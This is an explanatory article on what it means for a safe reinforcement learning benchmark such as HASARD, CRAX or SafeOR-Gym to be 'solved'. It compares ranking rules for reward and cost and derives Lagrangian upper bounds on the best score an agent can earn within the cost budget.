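# Judging whether a safe reinforcement learning benchmark is solved: unconstrained and human reference scores

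## Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks and what "solved" could mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which the quickest way to earn reward does damage. These tasks also measure damage as a second number, called the cost, and limit how much of it may build up. Since 2019, researchers have published several collections of such tasks, called benchmarks, so that new training methods can be tested on the same problems. It is hard to judge whether a safe benchmark is solved, because usually nobody knows how much reward an agent could earn without exceeding the cost limit.

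### A minute in Remedy Rush

Remedy Rush is one of six tasks in *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), which is built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent moves through an enclosed area crowded with items, where health items earn reward and poison adds to the cost. Each play-through, or episode, starts from a random arrangement and lasts 2,100 time steps, or sixty seconds of game time. At each step the agent receives a small first-person image and picks an action such as moving forward, turning or jumping. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has seen into a probability for each possible action. Its return is the total reward it collects over an episode. Its average cost per episode must stay within a budget, which is 5 in Remedy Rush.

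*HASARD* keeps reward and cost separate. The software package's sample script runs a randomly acting agent in Remedy Rush and prints a total for each. Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent on reward alone. On the easiest level, its average return was 50.78 and its average cost was 52.44, more than ten times the budget. The best agent that stayed within the budget had a return of 38.19.

The usual formal model for such a task is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and a separate cost to contain. Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost per episode, and d for the budget. The objective is then:

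maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

A safe policy is one that meets the condition. The best safe score is the highest return any safe policy can reach. The unconstrained optimum is the highest return any policy can reach, safe or not, so it is never lower than the best safe score.

The constraint applies to average cost, so a Remedy Rush agent that incurs a cost of 10 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest counts as safe. An agent also gains nothing by staying far below the budget. Two agents with average costs of 1 and 5 count as equally safe, and only their returns separate them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei defend this feature in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer.

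### PPO, and the price of cost

Most of the agents in these benchmarks descend from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy, which a neural network computes. For each action, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much more reward followed than a second network had predicted. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A large adjustment based on one noisy batch could ruin a good policy, so PPO uses clipping. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction of its old value, often 20 per cent, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer improves the objective that PPO maximizes. The agent then plays a new batch, and the cycle repeats. In HASARD, training lasts 500 million steps. PPO improves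 the policy gradually, with no guarantee of reaching the best one, and its plain form ignores cost.

The simplest repair is to subtract cost from reward and leave PPO unchanged. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of an early benchmark, illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. If the fine is too high, Ray and colleagues add, the agent may fail to learn anything. No formula gives the fine that would produce the collision rate the designer wants.

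HASARD includes an agent of this kind, PPOCost, whose results in Remedy Rush fit the description. Tomilin and colleagues varied the weight on cost at the easiest level. A weight of 1.0 gave an average cost of 6.03, slightly over budget, and at a weight of 2.0 the agent collected nothing.

A Lagrangian method lets the designer fix the acceptable amount of cost and has the training procedure find the fine. Ray and colleagues state the idea as a problem with two opposed players:

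maximise over π, and minimise over λ ≥ 0, the quantity R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the fine. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit d, C(π) − d is positive, and raising λ can make the objective arbitrarily low. If the policy stays under the limit, the objective is lowest when λ is zero, which leaves the plain return. Maximising over policies therefore selects the safe policy with the highest return. In practice, the algorithm alternates between training the policy on reward minus λ times cost and updating λ. Each update measures the average cost, then raises λ if that cost is above d and lowers it if it is below. PPOLag is PPO with this loop added.

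PPOLag's cost is known to oscillate during training. Its multiplier is a running total of how far the cost has exceeded the budget, so it rises while the cost is too high and is still large after the cost has come down. The agent then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and the cost rises again. PPOPID, which Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020, sets the multiplier with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The controller also uses the size of the current excess and how fast the cost is changing, so it can react before the running total builds up. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a PID version earned about as much reward during training as the plain Lagrangian one and was strongly unsafe less often. In HASARD, PPOPID also achieved a higher return. On the easiest level of Collateral Damage, it earned 43.27 and PPOLag earned 29.09,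 at costs of 5.03 and 5.61 against a budget of 5.

Two more methods complete the HASARD line-up. PPOSauté adds the state of the safety budget to what the agent observes, so that the policy can depend on how much is left. P3O, in the description that Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, give, raises a penalty on cost step by step for as long as the agent violates the constraint, without the two-player update of a Lagrangian method. (The main text of the HASARD paper describes P3O differently, as a mixture of PPO, off-policy corrections and a "dual-clip" objective, but cites the same 2022 work.)

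### The benchmarks

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, set the pattern for later benchmarks. A simulated robot moves through a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and incurs a cost of 1 at every step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a moving obstacle. Three robots, three tasks and two densities of clutter make 18 constrained environments, and nine more without hazards are for debugging. Ray and colleagues set no cost budget for the environments because they regard that as the system designer's choice. In their own experiments they used a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows an agent to act unsafely in one step in forty. Ji and colleagues also used 25 in 2023, as did Tomilin's group for CRAX in 2026.

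Safety-Gymnasium (2023), from Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, includes Safety Gym's tasks and adds new robots, camera input and multi-agent tasks. It also has velocity tasks, in which a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs cost for breaking a speed limit. Ji and colleagues tested 16 algorithms on 54 environments. In making the case for a rival benchmark, HASARD later argued that much of this variety is superficial because the six single-robot velocity tasks amount to the same task repeated with different robots.

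HASARD (2025) sets its tasks in the video game Doom instead of using robots. Its agents work from first-person images, see only part of their surroundings, and have to judge distances and predict where moving creatures will be. Each task has three levels, and the higher levels add new mechanics as well as harder settings. In Volcanic Venture, for instance, the platforms above the lava are fixed on Level 1, change their layout at intervals on Level 2, and also sway on Level 3.

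| HASARD task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Default budget per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons to the starting zone | Carrying more than the agent's capacity | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | Gathering items on platforms | Standing on lava | 50 |
| Precipice Plunge | Descending to the bottom of a cave | Damage from falls | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up poison | 5 |
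| Collateral Damage | Hitting distant moving enemies with rockets | Harming neutral units | 5 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | Shooting explosive barrels | Harming neutral units or itself | 5 |

The budgets in the last column are inferred from an experiment in which Tomilin and colleagues also gave PPOLag one budget above the default and one below it. The values were 25, 50 and 75 for one group of tasks and 2.5, 5 and 7.5 for the other, so the defaults are 50 and 5. The costs of PPOLag and PPOPID in the main results cluster around those two numbers, which is consistent with this reading. Tomilin and colleagues chose the defaults by experiment rather than from an outside safety standard, aiming to make them demanding but leave some margin for error. A separate version of the benchmark sets the budget to zero and punishes any violation immediately, in some tasks by ending the episode. PPOLag earned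 almost no reward in five of the six tasks in that version.

Of two later suites, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) draws its tasks from operations research, with problems in planning, scheduling, power and chemical production. CRAX uses simulated robots, as earlier suites did, but runs both the physics and the training on a graphics processor, up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. It has eight tasks at three levels. In one, a spider-like robot must keep one more leg off the ground at each new level. Tomilin and colleagues ran seven safe methods on CRAX and found that none dominated across the tasks.

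### Four things "solved" can mean

Researchers in this field often use the word "solved" but seldom define it. OpenAI's announcement called the simplest Safety Gym environments "easy to solve". Ray and colleagues wrote that Lagrangian methods can make progress on, or even solve, the environments with the simplest robot. Yet in their results for the six constrained tasks with that robot, the better of the two Lagrangian methods averaged 0.565 of the return that PPO earned when it ignored cost. Whether that counts as a solution depends on how much of PPO's return a safe agent could earn, and the paper gives no figure for that. The paper does define success for a new algorithm as a higher return and less cost over the course of training, with a safe policy at the end. This criterion measures progress, but not how much further improvement is possible.

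In the strictest sense, a task is solved when an agent reaches the best safe score, leaving nothing to improve except perhaps the speed of training. This meaning follows from the CMDP objective, and it is the one researchers need when deciding whether better methods could still score higher on a benchmark.

In a looser sense, a task is solved once an agent does as well as a human player under the same budget. HASARD includes such a comparison, with an expert human playing its tasks. But people have slow reactions and limited patience, so a human score may be well below the best safe score, and an agent that matches it could still have much room to improve.

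Other benchmarks set a fixed score that counts as solved. OpenAI Gym, a general collection of reinforcement learning tasks from 2016, counted its pole-balancing task as solved at an average return of 195 over 100 consecutive episodes. Safe reinforcement learning benchmarks also publish a fixed number, the budget, but it limits cost and sets no minimum return, so an agent can meet it by doing nothing. PPOCost did this on the second level of Remedy Rush, finishing with a cost of 0.03 and a return of 0.01.

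Finally, researchers may call a benchmark solved, or at least used up, when methods all score about the same on it. Ji and colleagues came close to saying this of their velocity tasks, reporting that all the safe algorithms kept within the limit and that the differences in reward between them were "negligible". Their table only partly supports this. With the four-legged ant robot, seven of eight safe algorithms earned between 0.51 and 0.55 of PPO's return, but with the swimming robot, the algorithms that kept within the limit ranged from 0.50 to 0.91. Even a perfect tie would not settle whether a benchmark is solved in the strict sense, since eight related algorithms can all fall short in the same way.

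### Why HASARD's authors had to ask

Tomilin and colleagues asked whether HASARD was already solved, and the Level 1 results gave them some reason to. PPOPID's average cost was under the budget or within about 5 per cent of it in all six tasks. In Precipice Plunge, its return was 231.53, against 243.42 for the PPO agent that simply jumped, so a reader could think the task was solved.

Remedy Rush shows why the strict meaning of "solved" is hard to test. PPOPID earned 38.19 there and unconstrained PPO earned 50.78, and the published scores fit two explanations of the 12.6-point gap. If no safe policy can earn more than about 38, PPOPID is nearly perfect and the gap is the reward lost by avoiding poison. If some safe policy could earn 48, most of the gap is due to PPOPID's failure to find a better safe policy.

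For a small CMDP with few states and known probabilities, linear programming gives the best safe score exactly, and some of SafeOR-Gym's planning problems are regular enough for a conventional solver to compute an optimum. Doom has no such short list of states, because its state includes the position of every item and creature. Chance also affects what happens next, and the agent sees only what is in front of it. The designers state that an agent can always avoid cost and that refined strategies could earn more reward within the budget, but these statements describe the intended design and don't quantify how much improvement remains possible.

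Running a good method until its score stops rising may not reveal the best score possible within the cost budget, as HASARD's results show. On Level 1 of Precipice Plunge, PPOCost earned 237.72 at a cost of only 0.69. PPOPID earned less while using most of its budget, so it had evidently not found the best safe policy. Level 3 of Remedy Rush, which is dark for much of the time, is a starker example. PPOPID trained there for 500 million steps and earned 13.51. Tomilin and colleagues then split a shorter run of 300 million steps evenly over the three levels, from easy to hard. This agent had learned on an easier level to look for night-vision goggles, and it earned 18.82 on Level 3 at a cost of 4.90, which was within the budget.

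An agent's score within the budget thus shows that the best safe score is at least that high, allowing for sampling error, but not how much higher it could be. Benchmark papers have therefore compared agents against two substitutes for the best safe score: the return of an agent trained on reward alone and the score of a person doing the task by keyboard.

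## Scoring reward when only safe policies count

Return alone cannot rank agents in a CMDP, because the easiest way to raise return is usually to ignore the cost. On Level 1 of Collateral Damage, the HASARD task with rockets and neutral bystanders, unconstrained PPO earned a return of 78.61 and PPOPID earned 43.27. Ranking by return puts PPO first, even though its cost was 41.06, about eight times the budget of 5, while PPOPID's was 5.03. Ranking by cost alone doesn't work either, because an agent that never fires would come first.

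An agent that gets more reward than another at a lower cost is better, but in most pairs neither agent is better on both measures. Each benchmark therefore needs a rule for ranking agents by reward and cost together. The rules in use produce different rankings, and nearly all of them compare agents with one another instead of with the best safe score.

### Safety first

Ray and colleagues rank every Safety Gym agent that breaks the budget below every agent that keeps it, however much reward it earned. They then compare the safe agents on return and on cost rate, which covers the whole of training:

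cost rate = total cost during training ÷ total number of steps during training

If two safe agents have trained for equally long, one beats the other when it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure.

Ray and colleagues care about safety during training because they expect reinforcement learning to move out of simulators, and an accident during training in the real world does real harm. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. Multiplying the cost rate by the length of an episode gives the average cost per episode, which can be compared with the budget. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run that kept to the budget on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

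The rule can't rank some pairs of agents. Averaged over the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, PPOLag earned 0.24 of unconstrained PPO's return, with 0.245 of its cost rate. The same Lagrangian method built on TRPO, an older relative of PPO, earned 0.331 of PPO's return, with 0.265 of its cost rate. The TRPO version has the higher return but also the higher cost rate, so neither agent ranks above the other.

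The cost rate does not help judge whether a task is solved, because the best safe score depends only on the finished policy. An agent could reach that score with a high cost rate during training and still fail to beat a weaker agent with a lower one when the comparison includes cost rate.

### The cliff at the budget

When any safe policy ranks above every unsafe one, a small difference in cost can greatly change a method's rank. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. On Level 1 of Point Goal, where a simple robot visits a series of goals among hazards, PPOLag earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, a method that limits how far each update may move the policy, earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1. PPOLag is therefore the best safe method there, and FOCOPS ranks below every safe agent, including one that earned 27.1.

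HASARD has a more extreme case. Tomilin and colleagues' results table highlights the highest return among the methods within budget. On Level 2 of Collateral Damage, that is PPOSauté's 6.37, at a cost of 3.21. PPOPID and P3O each had a return more than four times as high, but they were excluded because their cost of 5.12 exceeded the budget by 0.12 of a bystander per episode.

Such near misses are common because Lagrangian methods tend to settle at a cost close to the budget. The measured cost is also an average over a limited number of episodes, so policies that score 24.9 and 25.1 may have the same true cost. The designers also chose the budgets, so a budget is not a natural boundary between harmless and harmful behavior.

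Counting only safe policies is still the correct reading of the CMDP objective, which gives no credit to a policy that breaks the constraint. For judging whether a task is solved, it is sensible to keep this rule but also report agents that narrowly break the constraint alongside the best safe agent. The return of an agent slightly over the limit shows roughly what to expect from one slightly under it.

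### How large a violation is

Ray and colleagues also measure how far an agent exceeds the budget. They need a scale that works across environments, so they divide the agent's excess by that of a reference agent, for which they use unconstrained PPO:

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) ÷ max(ε, J_c,ref − d)

Here J_c is the agent's average cost per episode, J_c,ref is the reference agent's, and ε, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. An agent within budget scores 0 and the reference agent normally scores 1. PPOLag averaged 0.026 over the 18 environments, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier safe method, averaged 0.593. Ray and colleagues accept an average within noise of zero as approximately safe, so a slight violation doesn't rule an algorithm out. They then compare the approximately safe algorithms on return, normalised in the same way, and on cost rate.

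The problem is that the score depends on how far the reference agent exceeded the cost budget. Two results from CRAX show this. On Level 1 of Humanoid Velocity, a running task with a speed limit, the method CRPO had a cost of 29.0. On Level 1 of Point Circle, where a robot orbits inside a boundary, P3O had the same cost. The budget was 25 in both tasks. Unconstrained PPO's cost was 1,153 in the first task and 45 in the second, so the formula converts the same excess of 4 into a violation of 0.004 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

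The formula stops being useful when the reference agent is itself within budget. For example, PPO's cost on Level 1 of Humanoid Height was 20.2, so the denominator is one millionth and an agent with a cost of 25.1 would score 100,000.

Dividing by the budget avoids both problems, and Tomilin and colleagues do this in CRAX for violations during training:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, C(t) − d) ÷ d

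C(t) is the average episode cost after t steps of training. A cumulative violation of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the budget by half the budget on average. This measure can distinguish runs that have the same cost rate. With a budget of 25, a run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25, but its cumulative violation is 0.5 instead of 0. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in cost rate, their own measure. However, cumulative violation ignores everything below the budget, so a run that stays at 24 scores the same as one that stays at 1. Ray and colleagues prefer to count every unsafe event for that reason.

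Methods that are safe at the end of training can still go far over the budget during it. Tomilin and colleagues computed cumulative violation for four methods. On Humanoid Velocity, all four were safe at the end, but only FOCOPS had stayed within the budget throughout. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself.

### Counting wins

CRAX summarises each method's results across eight tasks and three levels with two numbers. The first is the number of wins, counting each task and level on which the method earned the highest return of any safe method. The second is the percentage of tasks on which the method was safe. The table gives both, along with a recount of the wins from the published returns and costs with the cost limit raised by 2 per cent, to 25.5.

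| Method | Wins, limit 25 | Tasks kept safe | Wins, limit 25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 |
| PPOLag | 2 | 96% | 1 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 1 |

Three of the 24 wins go to a different algorithm. CRPO, which improves reward while its estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise, gains two of them and ties FOCOPS in total wins. One of the two is Level 3 of Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task, where CRPO had earned a reward of 140.0 at a printed cost of 25.0. FOCOPS had won that level with a reward of 125.4.

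Each column is easy to misread without the other. PPOLag was safe on 96 per cent of tasks, but that includes Level 3 of Spider Lift, where its return was 0.0. Unconstrained PPO ignores cost but still has two wins, both on tasks where the constraint was not binding because its behaviour was already within the budget. Those wins don't measure how well PPO handles safety.

A win also counts the same whatever its margin. P3O won Level 3 of Spider Lift with a return of 0.1 because the other safe methods earned 0.0. FOCOPS won Level 3 of Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, with 40.8 against 5.9 for the next safe method.

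Above all, the winning score may be far below the best achievable safe score. FOCOPS won Level 1 of Point Push with 64.3, while PPOLag earned 26.6. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping fraction from 0.3 to 0.1, PPOLag reached 81.2 with a cost of 24.9. This one setting had decided the order, and PPOLag's new safe score was almost 17 points above FOCOPS's winning score.

### The Pareto set and a sliding weight

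In *SafeOR-Gym*, the ranking starts from the trade-off between reward and violation, with no cliff at the budget. An algorithm belongs to the Pareto set if no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower violation. To choose among the members, Ramanujam and her co-authors rescale reward and violation to run from 0 to 1 within each environment. They then compute:

S = αR − (1 − α)C

R and C are the rescaled reward and violation, and α is the weight on reward, from 0 (only safety counts) to 1 (only reward counts). The calculation covers 101 evenly spaced values of α, and the algorithm that ranks first at the most values is the best performer.

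This can rank a wildly unsafe algorithm first. In SchedMaintEnv-v0, the agent schedules production and maintenance for three compressors over a month. Its reward is the negative of production and outside purchasing costs, while unmet demand adds to a separate safety cost, so the agent can raise its reward by producing too little. The best performers there are SACLag and SACPID, two safe versions of an algorithm that learns from stored past experience. Both had a reward of −274 and a safety cost of 11,461, against a budget of 25. TRPOLag, the Lagrangian version of TRPO, was the only one of the eight algorithms within the budget, with a reward of −1,273 and a safety cost of 19.85.

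If the lowest and highest rewards among the eight algorithms are set to 0 and 1, and costs are rescaled the same way, SACLag and SACPID have a cost of 0.98, while FOCOPS, whose actual cost was 616, has a cost of only 0.05. SACLag and SACPID then come first at 40 of the 101 weights, TRPOLag at 36 and FOCOPS at 25. A cost 458 times the budget has become a penalty of less than one point, on the same scale as the reward. *SafeOR-Gym* warns that rescaling can shrink large differences in violation and favour high-reward methods.

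The Pareto set also has the opposite weakness. An agent that does nothing belongs to the set whenever its cost is lower than every other agent's. Membership is easy to achieve because it requires only that no other agent be better on both reward and cost.

*SafeOR-Gym* has a separate criterion based on the best safe score. An environment counts as solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm's reward is within 35 per cent of the optimum and its violation is below 25. HASARD has no known optimum, so this criterion cannot be applied to it.

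### Three agents, three winners

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule. Three agents play three tasks, each with a budget of 25.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | return 40, cost 20 | return 40, cost 20 | return 40, cost 20 |
| B | return 60, cost 24 | return 60, cost 24 | return 60, cost 26 |
| C | return 100, cost 60 | return 100, cost 60 | return 100, cost 60 |

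Safety Gym's rule, applied strictly to the whole set of tasks, ranks A first because A is the only agent that is safe on every task. The rule does not rank B and C relative to each other.

B ranks first when wins are counted as in CRAX. It has the highest safe return on two tasks, A wins the third because B is over budget there, and C wins none. B is safe on 67% of tasks, A on 100% and C on 0%.

C ranks first on all three tasks under the sliding weight. All three agents are in the Pareto set. On each of the first two tasks, C leads at 43 of the 101 weights, B at 34 and A at 24. On the third, C leads at 44, A at 32 and B at 25.

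For judging whether the tasks are solved, these rankings are less useful than the safe returns known to be possible, which are 60 on the first two tasks and 40 on the third. B's result hints that the third task allows more, but the table doesn't show how much more is possible on any of the three.

### Merging reward and harm into one score

The simplest ranking subtracts harm from reward at a fixed rate:

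merged score = return − w × cost

The same idea applies when a benchmark sets no limit on a harm. SafeLife is a set of puzzle levels that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life in 2019. It measures an agent's side effects by comparing the board with how it would have evolved without the agent. A researcher who wants one number per agent must decide how many points to deduct for a disturbed pattern.

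In HASARD's Level 1 results for Collateral Damage, the method with the highest merged score depends on w. Unconstrained PPO leads when w is below about 0.58, PPOCost from there to about 1.23, P3O up to about 3.46, and PPOPID beyond that. At w = 1, a natural-looking choice where one bystander cancels one enemy, PPOCost ranks first with a cost of 24.04, nearly five times the budget.

Ray and colleagues object to safety methods that rely on a single reward function because these methods mix what the agent should achieve with what it must not do. The same objection applies to a merged score, though such a score makes sense when harm and reward are exchangeable, as when both are sums of money. If the weight w equals the multiplier λ that a Lagrangian method searches for, the best safe policy also has the highest merged score, but finding that λ requires solving the task first.

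### Return at several budgets

A researcher can train agents at several budgets and plot return against budget. Tomilin and colleagues did this for PPOLag on Level 1 of HASARD, with one budget below the default and one above it. PPOLag kept close to each budget and earned lower returns when the budget was tighter. In some tasks, the change in return was out of proportion to the change in budget.

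In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues used budgets of 15, 25 and 35. They found that PPOLag lost substantially more return when the budget fell from 25 to 15 than it gained when the budget rose from 25 to 35.

The best safe score would behave in much the same way. It cannot fall as the budget grows, because every policy that is safe under the smaller budget is also safe under the larger. Tightening the budget also lowers the score by at least as much as an equal loosening raises it. For example, a policy could toss a coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for a budget of 15 and the best for a budget of 35. Its average cost would be at most 25 and its average return would be halfway between the two, so the best safe score at 25 must be at least that high. The slope of this curve is the return gained per unit of extra budget, and where the curve is smooth it equals the multiplier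 λ.

A plot of reward against budget shows whether a conclusion depends on the budget chosen, which a score at a single budget cannot show. If two methods' curves cross, neither method is better at every budget. But each curve also depends on the method used to produce it. PPOPID earned far more reward than PPOLag on Level 1 of Collateral Damage under the same budget. A curve drawn from PPOLag alone therefore combines the reward given up to stay safe with the reward lost through PPOLag's own failures, and readers can't tell the two apart from its shape.

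### Average cost, every episode, or none at all

All of these scores average cost over episodes. Ray and colleagues list several other possible safety requirements. A chance constraint limits how often the total cost may pass a threshold. Another constraint limits the average cost over the worst fraction of episodes, and a third sets a separate limit for each state. A designer can also require that every episode stay within the budget, or that no cost ever occur.

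The Remedy Rush agent in the earlier example, with a cost of 10 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest, is safe on average. With the same return, it fails if only one episode in ten may exceed a cost of 5. It also fails if the limit of 5 applies to the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes, which is 10.

Stricter safety requirements exclude more policies, so the best safe score can only stay the same or fall. An agent might reach the best safe score under one requirement and not count as safe under another. The main results tables for HASARD and CRAX give average costs, which cannot show whether an agent was safe in every episode. CRAX defines a safe policy as one whose expected cost is within the limit from every starting state, but its test uses the average cost over 128 episodes. A policy that exceeds the limit on difficult layouts and stays well below it on easy ones could pass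 that test without meeting the definition.

HASARD's zero-cost version applies the strictest requirement and also changes the game's rules. Touching lava in Volcanic Venture kills the agent, and exceeding the carrying capacity in Armament Burden makes it drop every weapon. Tomilin and colleagues ran three methods on Level 1. PPOLag earned little reward on five of the six tasks, as the table shows.

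| Task, zero-cost version | PPO return | PPOLag return | PPOLag cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 13.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Volcanic Venture | 15.47 | 1.15 | 12.49 |
| Remedy Rush | 18.09 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Collateral Damage | 10.12 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Precipice Plunge | 38.40 | 194.4 | 0.65 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 3.73 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The agent learns about danger by running into it, and here each encounter is penalized so heavily that it learns to stay passive before it has learned the task. Even so, PPOLag's average cost was zero, to two decimal places, only in Armament Burden, where its reward was 0.01. If the requirement is read literally, PPOLag fails it on the other five tasks.

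Precipice Plunge is the exception on return, because PPO leaps, takes damage and ends the episode with a small reward, while PPOLag learns to climb down. PPOLag's average cost of 0.65 suggests that it still falls occasionally, although Tomilin and colleagues describe it as reaching the bottom without a single fall. If each failure adds a cost of 10, as PPO's average of 10.00 implies, PPOLag fails in about one episode in fifteen.

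That result also shows that PPOLag missed a better safe policy in the default run. With a budget of 50 and no sudden end to the episode, it earned only 147.24 on the same level, although a careful descent earns just as much under these looser rules as under the strict ones. Tomilin and colleagues suggest training with a budget that shrinks gradually to zero, so that the agent learns the task before mistakes are penalized so heavily, but they leave the experiment to others.

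## Bounds on the best safe score, and tasks where it can be computed

Finding out how much more a safe policy could earn requires bounds that hold for every possible policy, because comparing agents with one another leaves out policies nobody has trained. An upper bound on the best safe score is a number that the score provably cannot exceed, and a lower bound is one it provably reaches or exceeds. If the two are close, little room for improvement is left, even if the best policy is unknown.

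### Three routes and a budget of 5

Take a delivery game in which the agent picks one of three routes in each episode. The budget allows an average cost of 5.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 7 | 4 |
| Fast | 10 | 20 |

An agent that ignores cost always takes the fast route, so the unconstrained optimum is 10, and the best safe score cannot be higher.

A player who always takes the middle route earns 7 at a cost of 4, which is within the budget, so the best safe score is at least 7. This holds whether the player is a person, a neural network or a simple script. Any player who stays within the budget gives a valid lower bound, but playing badly gives a lower one than playing well.

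The middle route leaves one unit of the budget unused. An agent can use it by taking the fast route in one episode out of sixteen and the middle route in the other fifteen. Its average cost is then (15 × 4 + 20) ÷ 16 = 5, and its average return is (15 × 7 + 10) ÷ 16 = 7.1875, which is the best safe score. If the designer required every episode to stay within 5, the agent could not take the fast route, and the best safe score would be 7.

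The unconstrained optimum is therefore about 39 per cent too high here, and the gap can be much larger. Suppose the fast route gave a reward of 100 at a cost of 2,000. The unconstrained optimum would be 100, but a safe agent could take that route only once in 1,996 episodes, so the best safe score would be about 7.05. If the fast route instead gave a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, the constraint would not be binding, and the unconstrained optimum would equal the best safe score.

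Mixing policies also raises the lower bounds that published results provide. On Level 2 of Collateral Damage in HASARD, PPOSauté had the highest safe return, 6.37, only because PPOPID narrowly exceeded the cost budget of 5. If the published averages are accurate, an agent that used PPOPID's policy in 93 episodes out of 100 and PPOSauté's in the other seven would have an average cost of 4.99 and a return above 24. The best safe score on that level would then be at least 24, nearly four times the figure highlighted in the results table.

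### Putting a price on cost

The multiplier λ from the Lagrangian methods supplies a whole family of upper bounds. For any λ ≥ 0, define:

g(λ) = max over all policies π of [R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)]

The quantity in brackets is the penalised return. A safe policy has C(π) ≤ d, so for any λ ≥ 0 the term λ(C(π) − d) is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot lower the return. A safe policy's return is therefore at most its penalised return, which is at most g(λ), the maximum penalised return over all policies. This includes the best safe policy, so g(λ) is an upper bound on the best safe score for every λ ≥ 0, regardless of how the task works.

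In the delivery game, it is enough to compare the three routes, since a mixture's penalised return is an average of theirs.

| λ | Slow | Middle | Fast | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 3/16 | 4.9375 | 7.1875 | 7.1875 | 7.1875 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | −5 | 9 |

When λ is zero, cost carries no penalty and g equals the unconstrained optimum. When λ is 0.5, the bound is 7.5, so the player on the middle route, who scores 7, is at most half a point below the best safe score. When λ is 3/16, the bound is 7.1875, which is exactly what the fifteen-to-one mixture earns. Since the upper and lower bounds are equal, the mixture is optimal, and there is no need to check other mixtures.

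The number 3/16 is also the ratio of added reward to added cost when switching from the middle route to the fast one, which adds 3 points of reward and 16 of cost. A higher multiplier loosens the bound again because the formula raises a policy's score for every unit of budget left unused. At λ = 1, this bonus gives the slow route the highest penalised return, 9.

### When the least bound is exact

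The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes g(λ). The difference between that minimum and the best safe score is called the duality gap. The gap is zero in the delivery game, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the same for a broad class of tasks. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs. It also requires Slater's condition, which is that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. In the delivery game, the slow route provides that room.

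Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not in general average their returns, so the result is not obvious. The proof instead uses a policy's occupation measure, which records how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. For any blend of two policies' frequencies, some third policy produces exactly that blend, so it also has the blended return and cost. The curve of best safe score against budget therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points, as in the coin-toss argument. This shape, together with Slater's condition, rules out a gap.

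Occupation measures had already served a more practical purpose. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used them to turn a CMDP with finitely many states into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. For the delivery game, with x, y and z as the shares of episodes on the slow, middle and fast routes, the program is:

maximise 4x + 7y + 10z, subject to 4y + 20z ≤ 5, x + y + z = 1, and x, y, z ≥ 0

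For a game with many steps, the linear program needs one variable for each pair of state and action, giving how often the agent takes that action in that state. It also needs one equation per state to ensure that the agent acts there only as often as it arrives. Solving the dual of this program amounts to finding the smallest g(λ).

Paternain and colleagues study discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come, over infinitely many steps. But benchmarks usually report undiscounted totals over an episode. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman covers undiscounted totals and also finds no duality gap under suitable conditions.

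HASARD's zero-cost version fails Slater's condition because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the theorem does not guarantee that the gap is zero. The gap can still be zero when the condition fails. In the delivery game with a budget of 0, for example, the smallest g(λ) is 4, which is what the slow route earns.

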